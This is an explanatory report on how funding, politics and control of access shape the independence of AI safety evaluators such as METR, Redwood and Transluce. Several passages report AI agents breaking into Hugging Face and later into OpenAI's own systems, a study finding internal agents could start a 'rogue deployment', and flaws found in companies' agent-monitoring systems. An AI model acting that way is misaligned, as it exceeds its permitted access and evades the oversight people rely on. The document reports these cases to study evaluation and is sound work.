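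### How government institutes see unreleased models

Government institutes can examine models that most professors never see. The best-funded is Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models, studies ways to make them safer and gives grants to outside researchers. It has voluntary agreements with companies to examine new models before release, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

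The institute has no customers to lose, so it can criticise methods that the whole industry uses. It wrote in a November 2026 letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". It added that there was no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

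Voluntary agreements give the institute no right of access. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the White House wanted to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners.

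Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain US organisations. Kelly (2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The public learned that the institute lacked the model partly through a letter from its director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it still had some access.

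By October the position had improved. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

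The dispute could arise without any company objecting to the institute's findings, because a foreign government had its own security reasons for restricting access and had power over the companies. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so it had little to offer in return except expertise and goodwill.

### What ministers control

A directorate is part of its department, so ministers can rename it, change its priorities or cut its budget without passing a law. Britain's institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both had "AI Safety" in their names until 2025. A new name need not change the daily work, but staff can infer from it which risks ministers want to hear about.

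The American institute may have changed its name again. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV on 30 November 2026, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The same story puts its funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. Yet the American government can get models that the British institute can't. The executive order of June 2026 only asks developers for early access, but few companies want to offend the White House. Access depends more on political power over the companies than on the institute's size, although an institute with little money may not be able to make much use of its access.

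Britain's October 2026 budget included an additional £120 million for its institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. As part of the same package, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models to a separate government biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The institute's testers do not depend on those credits, but the ministers who oversee the institute now have more to lose from a dispute with either company.

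Ministers can also put an institute's findings to political use. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has made AI safety the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency. He quoted the AI Security Institute's November letter to a parliamentary committee and asked the institute to publish it the same afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries. The institute is also close to the centre of government through its vice-chair, Jade Leung, who is security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

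That closeness helps a warning reach people who can act on it, but it also gives staff a reason to emphasise dangers that support the prime minister's campaign. The letter is somewhat reassuring because the institute described itself as "highly uncertain" about its central claim that AI could outrun human control, and Burnham read out that qualification.

American testers face the opposite political pressure. A CAISI scientist who found strong evidence that AI could take over would contradict President Trump, who calls that idea a hoax and has dismissed international guardrails. Civil servants may have more protection against being fired, but a minister can still shelve their reports.

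A law could remove some of these weaknesses. Under the MONITOR Act's approval rule, for example, American testers would no longer depend on companies' consent. But they would still work for the executive branch, so to make them independent, Congress would also have to let them publish their findings without a political appointee's permission.

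## Who pays for and staffs the independent institutes

Some donors to independent institutes work for the AI companies the institutes study. Others own shares in those companies, personally or through a foundation. An institute can therefore refuse all payments from AI companies and still depend partly on their success.

### The budgets of three institutes

METR, which accepts free use of AI companies' models but not their money, got its first large donation through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $38 million for a collaboration with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles that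 figure to get an annual rate of $142 million, which could overstate METR's yearly funding because a donor's commitment can cover several years and new commitments may not continue at that pace.

METR's named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt. Britain's AI Security Institute also contributes, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. The donor list is incomplete, since METR also thanks "many others" without naming them.

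METR no longer accepts donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, according to its page *Why donate?*. In *FYI*, a fundraising appeal from about 2025, it was open to donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. The policy changed sometime between that appeal and late 2026, but METR's donation pages don't give a date or a reason.

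The old rule would have allowed almost half of METR's budget to come from the staff of companies it was assessing. Two developments in that period would have made the rule harder to defend. Anthropic's employees were about to become much richer, and in February 2026 the company revised its safety policy to recommend reviews by outside bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes both.

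The new ban may still let employees' money reach METR through pooled funds. METR accepts grants from such funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy, which collects money from many donors and decides where to send it. Transformer expects Longview to receive gifts from Anthropic employees. Because those employees wouldn't be directing their money to METR, the wording of the ban seems to allow it.

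Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, accepts money from employees of AI companies and publishes how much it gets. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. None of this money came with restrictions on how Transluce could spend it. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and has done no paid evaluations, although its policy allows both if it discloses them.

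The combined figure of 38 percent could understate Transluce's links to AI wealth, because Transluce's policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for an AI developer when they gave. It wouldn't count a former employee who kept a large block of shares, or an outside investor.

Redwood Research depends more on one funder. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other institute after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the grant helped pay for one of the most important outside investigations of an AI company so far.

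### Coefficient Giving and its Anthropic shares

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his fortune. Open Philanthropy began as the organisation that chose Good Ventures' grants. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now also advises other wealthy donors. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety, according to an Associated Press story published by KSL in November 2026.

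Coefficient Giving has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where evidence and calculation suggest their money will do the most good. Many people in the movement think that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, so they funded AI safety research long before most other donors did. Several of today's institutes might not exist without their support.

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. According to Protos, Forbes reported that he and Tuna moved Anthropic shares into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated that it was at most 0.8 percent of the company. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, 0.8 percent would be worth about $7.7 billion.

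Coefficient Giving also funds some journalism about AI safety. It is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its articles, and Protos reports that it supplied most of the 2025 funding of Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell doesn't let donors control its reporting, but the funding is relevant to readers who want an outside view of Coefficient Giving's influence.

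### What Anthropic's listing could add

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its employees had all promised to give shares away.

| Source | Terms | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion |
| Employees | Shares they have pledged to charities of their choice | $23 billion |
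| Company matching | Three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff, one for one for newer staff | $53 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of the company's shares | $80 billion |

The founders' figure comes from the Associated Press and uses the listing price. It agrees with the holdings in Anthropic's amended prospectus, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces. The seven founders own about 1.70 billion ordinary shares in total, and 80 percent of those at $83 each comes to about $113 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that the other three figures are TechCrunch's estimates at a price of about $95. Anthropic's filing reserves more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September.

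Matching makes it harder to separate employees' money from the company's. If a longer-serving employee gives shares worth $100,000, Anthropic adds $300,000, so the charity receives $400,000, three-quarters of it from Anthropic. In 2025 Transluce could report that 32 percent of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and none from Anthropic. A matched gift would include both kinds of money, and an institute that counted all of it as an employee's donation would hide the company's share.

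The Public Benefit Fund is company money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* describes it as a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. The board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. If it later supports AI safety, an institute that refuses company payments would have to refuse its grants too.

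Even a small part of these gifts could greatly change AI safety research. Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's matching total about $76 billion. If 1 percent of that went to independent institutes, they would receive $760 million, more than ten times what METR raised in its record half-year. Some of it could reach organisations that review Anthropic's work. According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of the company's safety policy, wrote that employees could be "a major source of donations" for such nonprofits.

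The money may arrive slowly, or not at all. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some will put them into donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but can pay charities years later. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report, says that the founders can withdraw their voluntary pledges and that Anthropic's shares had fallen below the listing price by the following Tuesday. By then, a budget based on TechCrunch's price of $95 would have been at least 12 percent short.

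It is also unclear how many employees want to support AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety and to groups associated with effective altruism, but other charities, including those working on extreme poverty and animal welfare, are seeking donations from Anthropic's staff too. Dagens PS reports that more than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10 percent of their income through Giving What We Can, a pledge scheme linked to effective altruism. That is equivalent to only about 1 percent of Anthropic's staff of about 5,300, although those who joined early may own a disproportionate share of the stock.

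Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes from this that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

### Measuring an institute's dependence

Critics and defenders often argue about whether an institute takes "AI money" without saying how they would measure it. At least three measures are useful, and they can lead to opposite conclusions: the share of income that comes from people linked to AI companies, the share that comes from the largest single donor, and how far income would fall if AI companies' stock lost half its value.

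Suppose three institutes each receive $20 million a year. For simplicity, assume every donor gives a fixed fraction of their wealth each year and company employees hold all their wealth in AI shares.

- Institute A receives $100,000 from each of 80 employees of AI companies, or $8 million in all. Six foundations with no AI shares give $2 million each.
- Institute B receives $16 million from one foundation, which keeps a tenth of its wealth in AI shares. Four government grants of $1 million make up the rest.
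- Institute C receives $4 million from each of five foundations. Early investors in AI set them up, and 70 percent of their wealth is still in AI shares.

The fall in income is half of the sum, over all donors, of each donor's share of income multiplied by the share of that donor's wealth in AI stock:

Fall = ½ × (*s*₁*a*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂ + …)

Here *s* is the share of the institute's income that a donor provides, and *a* is the share of that donor's wealth held in AI companies. For Institute C, the result is half of 100 percent × 70 percent, or 35 percent.

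| | Institute A | Institute B | Institute C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from company employees | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Income from the largest donor | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Fall in income if AI shares halve | 20% | 4% | 35% |

Institute A looks worst if we consider only money from company employees, but no single donor could close it. One foundation could close Institute B by not renewing a grant. Institute C takes no money from company employees and has no dominant donor, but it would lose the most in a crash.

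The measures also point to different kinds of pressure. Researchers at Institute A might hesitate to criticise a company whose staff pay many of their salaries. Those at Institute B have to keep one foundation happy, whatever its views on AI. Researchers at Institute C have little reason to soften a report on any one model, because a single report seldom changes the value of the whole industry. They have more reason to avoid recommending a long pause in AI development, because a pause could reduce the value of every AI company.

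Donors' holdings can also give them a reason to favour one company over another. A foundation with a large stake in Anthropic could gain from a report that damages OpenAI. Transluce partly addresses this by disclosing with each evaluation whether it has taken money from the evaluated company's immediate competitors or their employees.

The published figures do not fully show who pays for and staffs any of the three real institutes. METR lists its donors but not how much each gave, and Transluce's policy gives proportions without naming donors. If the 38 percent of Transluce's income that comes from company employees moved in proportion to AI share prices, halving those prices would cut its total income by 19 percent, before any effect on its other donors.

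Redwood's exposure to Anthropic's share price depends on how much of Moskovitz and Tuna's charitable wealth is in Anthropic. The latest available tax filing for Good Ventures lists $10.1 billion in assets. If the Anthropic shares are separate from these and worth $7.7 billion, they make up about 43 percent of the combined total, and halving their price would reduce that total by about 22 percent. If the shares are worth $500 million, as Forbes earlier estimated, the same fall would reduce the total by about 2 percent. Coefficient Giving could keep paying existing grants from its other assets, so its grantees might not notice a fall in the share price for years.

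### Staff who move between companies, funders and institutes

Many people in AI safety have worked for more than one type of organisation, whether AI company, funder or independent institute. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, worked at OpenAI in 2017 when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, according to *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a critical briefing by The Citizens. Karnofsky later advised the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew.

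Karnofsky has since moved from funding AI safety to working at Anthropic, where he led the revision of the policy that recommends outside reviews. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This doesn't make the policy a bad one, but a founder of the field's largest funder now helps decide what Anthropic will ask of outside reviewers, some of whom depend on that funder.

Others have moved from companies to institutes. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025 after complaining about its self-promotion, now works at METR. Page Hedley was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and then directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. He now runs Guidelight, which belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that promotes independent evaluations. People also move among the institutes. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating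 officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

Institutes have good reason to hire from AI companies. A company's arguments for the safety of its model can depend on details of how it trained the model, and someone who has trained such models is more likely to notice a weak step in those arguments. METR explained in its 2025 appeal that it had to recruit people who might otherwise join AI companies, and that the companies' rapidly rising pay made this harder. The need to compete with that pay gives institutes a reason to seek large donations, and AI company employees may be the fastest-growing source of them.

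Not all of the institutes' staff come from companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions hiring researchers from leading PhD programmes, converting contractors to full-time staff and recruiting the founder of a nonprofit. The careers described above show that the institutes and companies share some of the same people, but not what proportion of staff have moved between them.

The prospect of a future job at an AI company may affect an evaluator's independence more than a past job there. Former employees can sell their shares, and an institute can keep them away from evaluations of their old company. Cunningham had also criticised OpenAI before he left, so his career there is poor evidence that he would be lenient towards it. But an evaluator who hopes to join a company next year has nothing to declare, and other people may not know about that hope. Many evaluators could be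 in that position when the company pays several times as much as the institute.

### The dispute over indirect funding

The most detailed recent criticism comes from Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the studies of industry influence on social media research. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter about embedded evaluators, urging AI companies to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asked whether the forum's own members meet that description.

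Bak-Coleman mapped the connections among billionaires, AI companies, charities and evaluators. He repeatedly found that billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among all of them. He doubts that putting a nonprofit between a company and its evaluator removes the influence. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money paid for the inspectors.

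He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He grants that a few of the forum's members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, are largely outside this network. His main concern is legitimacy, so showing that the evaluators are honest would not fully answer it.

The comparison with oil and tobacco is useful but too harsh in one respect. The tobacco companies paid for their research council directly, and their lawyers chose some of its projects. Nobody has shown that Anthropic chooses what METR, Transluce or Redwood studies with money from Anthropic's employees or investors. But the public can't easily tell a harmless tie from a harmful one, and Bak-Coleman is right that a statement of good intentions doesn't help.

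A cruder version of the criticism reached many more people in September 2026, when a post by Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, drew nearly 5 million views. Bass alleged that Anthropic promotes stories of AI doom to raise the value of Moskovitz's shares. He said those shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR, and that METR then gives Anthropic suspiciously favourable reviews. He called for a congressional investigation. Protos reported the allegation without checking whether it was true.

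Several links in that chain are missing or weak. METR does not name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its donors, though its list is incomplete. Berger replied that the Anthropic shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, but it groups private investments under general headings, so it neither confirms nor rules out a holding. Coefficient Giving's co-founder does have a family tie to Anthropic, but that does not show that anyone influenced a METR report.

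International bodies face similar complaints. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI, and governments appoint its members from a list drawn up by the secretary-general. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that neither the panel's first report nor the documents about its organisation address its independence from industry or governments. In September a Byline Times investigation found that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

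Moskovitz answered the criticism of his shares by saying that they are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him "no personal benefit". If so, he doesn't get richer when Anthropic's value rises, and the claim that he profits from favourable reviews is wrong. But a rise in Anthropic's value still increases the money available for grants, and someone who cares deeply about the charities they support may want their foundation's investments to do well for that reason alone. His reply also doesn't apply to employees who give away some of their shares and keep the rest. Even after giving away 80 percent, Anthropic's founders would have kept about $28 billion at the listing price.

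Institutes also reply that their donors have no editorial control. Transluce refuses any money that would give a funder power over its publications or put a subject off limits. This is a strong answer to the charge that donors can suppress reports, since Transluce's donors have no right even to delay one. But a donor who dislikes a report can still stop giving. Having many donors keeps that risk small, but it is considerable when one foundation pays for most of an institute's work, as Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood illustrates.

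METR's publications are the best evidence against Bass's claim of favourable reviews. Its June 2026 report found that AI agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without the company's permission. That is alarming, but the heads of AI companies often give similar warnings. A randomised trial by METR was probably less welcome to these companies, which sell AI tools, because it found that experienced programmers consistently overestimate how much such tools help them.

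METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own agents and reported finding several new vulnerabilities, which weakens Anthropic's claim to be careful. But Anthropic had allowed the test, so it doesn't show what would happen if METR wanted to publish something Anthropic had tried to keep secret.

These publications show that indirect ties haven't stopped METR from criticising AI companies, but they are little evidence about institutes that never got funding. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Funders reject most applicants for ordinary reasons, so the refusal alone doesn't prove her point. But according to Transformer, PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much of the money from Anthropic's shares.

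This would be industrial selection by donors instead of companies. Some Anthropic employees may well pay for research that could hurt the company, just as some drug company employees support critics of their industry. But if most of them prefer to fund institutes that work with AI companies over groups that want to stop those companies, the institutes will grow faster. Karnofsky has argued for measures that let companies reduce risks without slowing down, and many of his colleagues presumably agree.

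Donors whose wealth comes from outside AI and who hold different opinions about it can correct a bias in who gets funded, which promises about editorial control and moving shares into a foundation cannot do. METR's mix of old American foundations, individual donors and a British government institute is therefore a better defence than either measure, as long as gifts from AI fortunes don't come to outweigh the rest.

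## How control of access gives companies leverage over outsiders

METR can get an unreleased AI model only from the company that built it, not from a donor. The company is also the only source of its internal records and the staff who understand them. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR wrote that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to have "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

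Free use of a company's models is valuable in itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR could have paid for this from its donations, but many smaller institutes could not. OpenAI doesn't sell its internal logs, so donations can't replace access to them.

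A company can also punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding by refusing access next time, and it doesn't have to give a reason.

### A repeated bargain

An evaluator usually hopes to work with the same company again. The company provides models, documents and staff time, and in return gets expertise, a list of faults to fix and a verdict that outsiders trust more than its own. Both can gain from another engagement, but the company can more easily do without one. No US federal law requires it to give any outside evaluator access, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators.

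Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether to publish an unflattering claim. Publishing it has some value to the public, *b*, but raises the chance that the company will refuse further access by *q*. If all future access is worth *F*, an evaluator who cares only about informing the public should publish when:

*b* > *q* × *F*

The numbers below are invented and use arbitrary units of public value.

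| Situation | Added chance of refusal (*q*) | Value of future access (*F*) | Publish only claims worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Deep access | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Deep access, and the company has another evaluator ready | 15% | 400 | 60 |
| A law guarantees access | 0% | 400 | 0 |

Even an evaluator with no selfish motive withholds some claims in the first three situations. It drops minor criticisms first, but still publishes a sufficiently important finding. An evaluator with better access withholds more, because it has more to lose.

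A company will invite an evaluator back if the harm it expects from another report is smaller than the report's benefits plus the embarrassment of being seen to refuse. A public promise to admit evaluators makes refusing more embarrassing, but the company avoids that embarrassment if its agreement lets it leave without anyone knowing.

Companies also control when outside evaluators can test a model and for how long. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to examine the company's Astra model for five business days before release, but received only four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, said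 the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Companies' leverage over outside evaluators is limited because good evaluators are scarce. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the world has a few dozen evaluation organisations. A company that wants a credible assessment of its most secret work has even fewer to choose from, because the evaluator must also be able to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits details of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename. These precautions make METR less risky to invite, which strengthens its position.

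METR has not yet lost its access to Anthropic over its criticism. Two months after its critical test of the company's agent monitoring, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR far deeper access that August. In the formula, *q* may be small for careful criticism, at least at Anthropic. But outsiders can see only the criticisms METR chose to publish, so they don't know how Anthropic would have reacted to any that METR held back.

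### Four engagements in 2026

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early tests of companies' unreleased models as pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. More recently, in a note on its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had a veto over the post, which the company's communications and legal team had to approve.

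Four other engagements that METR published in 2026 had different terms:

| Published | Subject | Time | Company's control over the text | What METR could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March | Each company could remove its own non-public information but could not veto the report | METR chose to mention only those it judged highly relevant |
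| August | How OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in | Six days on site | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work | Whether important information was missing |
| October | OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents | 21 July to 11 August | METR agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
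| November | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | 12 August to 29 October | Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions | Whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on it |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is the only one that covered several companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication for information, not for approval.

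METR itself offered companies the option to leave the pilot silently at any time before they approved the release of their information. This was the pilot's weakest point, because readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may have looked safer than the industry as a whole.

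OpenAI had much more control over the August investigation, which METR carried out with Redwood Research. OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators read came from the last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the scope as that week alone. The investigation left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times that the later intrusion was probably more important for judging the incident's severity, according to a story carried by The Indian Express.

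The three investigators also had little time. OpenAI first invited them for two days, and they could read the logs only in its offices. It asked them back twice, and they eventually received about 1,300 very long transcripts. Spread evenly over six days, that would be about 72 transcripts per person per day, so they had AI models do much of the reading. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the AI's analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. These models were similar to the ones in the incident, so they may have had some of the same blind spots.

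Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, said the team did not understand the complex way the agents organised themselves until its last day there. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit. But it could have ended the visit after two days, and the public would have received a less accurate report without knowing it.

The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI treated even part of one agent's name as intellectual property. The investigators also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on the investigators' work, but they did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was outside their brief.

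METR wants future investigators to examine the causes of such incidents more directly. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked for ways to search training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests experiments that remove parts of the data to see how they affected the model. These would require considerably more cooperation from a company than reading logs.

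While the Hugging Face investigation was under way, METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report in August or soon after, while the public got a summary on 22 October. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

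OpenAI had a good reason to limit this publication, since a detailed account of a monitoring system's weaknesses could help someone evade it. Stopping the evaluators from disclosing redactions on their own is harder to justify. A statement that the company had removed something important would be of little use to an attacker, but would help readers judge how much to rely on the summary. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

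The November assessment had the deepest access and the heaviest redactions. METR received scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews that excluded especially sensitive topics. According to METR's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

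METR could still publish its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it thought the true figure could plausibly be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* describes in a German version of the report. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

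In these four engagements, better access did not lead to fuller publication. METR and Redwood published 91 pages after six days at OpenAI, whereas 11 weeks at Anthropic produced a report missing most of its best evidence. The more sensitive the material a company shares, the more it will want to remove from the published report. An agreement that gives an evaluator excellent access may therefore do little to help others check the evaluator's conclusions.

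### What good relations cost

METR has been unusually open about how this dependence affects its work. In the May report, it acknowledged that the need for good relations with companies influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit. It objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly serious. It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

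Wijk and colleagues similarly admitted in August that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected their decisions while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. The concern goes beyond METR's own access, because if OpenAI had regretted its invitation, other companies might have kept their incidents private, and the public would have lost information that no evaluator could replace.

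METR stands by the conclusions of both reports. In May, the companies had no power to approve the text, and after they read the draft, METR made only minor changes to correct it or add information. METR says the redactions it did not mention had no important effect on its conclusions. In August, the investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. They also praised the company for answering questions and supplying more data when they asked.

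These are reasonable grounds for trusting the central findings, which were hardly flattering, but weaker grounds for trusting the choice of what to leave out. A careful evaluator should drop a claim it can't defend, but deciding which claims are "relevant" takes judgement, and METR admits that its judgement was under pressure. It would be useful to check whether METR applied the same standard to flattering claims. Avoiding comparisons also gives a company less reason to improve, because nobody can tell if its rivals are safer.

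### Negotiating the terms for embedded evaluators

Control of access became more important when the companies promised to host embedded evaluators, because an outsider with an employee's access can see much more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

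Anthropic soon named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, whereas Accenture could lose a commercial partnership as well as access. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said independence and transparency were critical to trust in an evaluator. Anthropic was still deciding at that point what Faculty would see and how it would report.

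That month evaluators also published an open letter with their own minimum conditions, which more than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The last demand is central because an evaluator with a contractual right to publish anything may still hesitate if the company can end the arrangement afterwards.

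On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
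3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsider.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. A company could apparently comply by hiring an evaluator whose report went only to its own board. The accord strengthens evaluators as a group, since all six signatories have committed to working with an evaluator and few are available. But each company picks its own, and an evaluator that insists on publishing may lose the work to one that doesn't.

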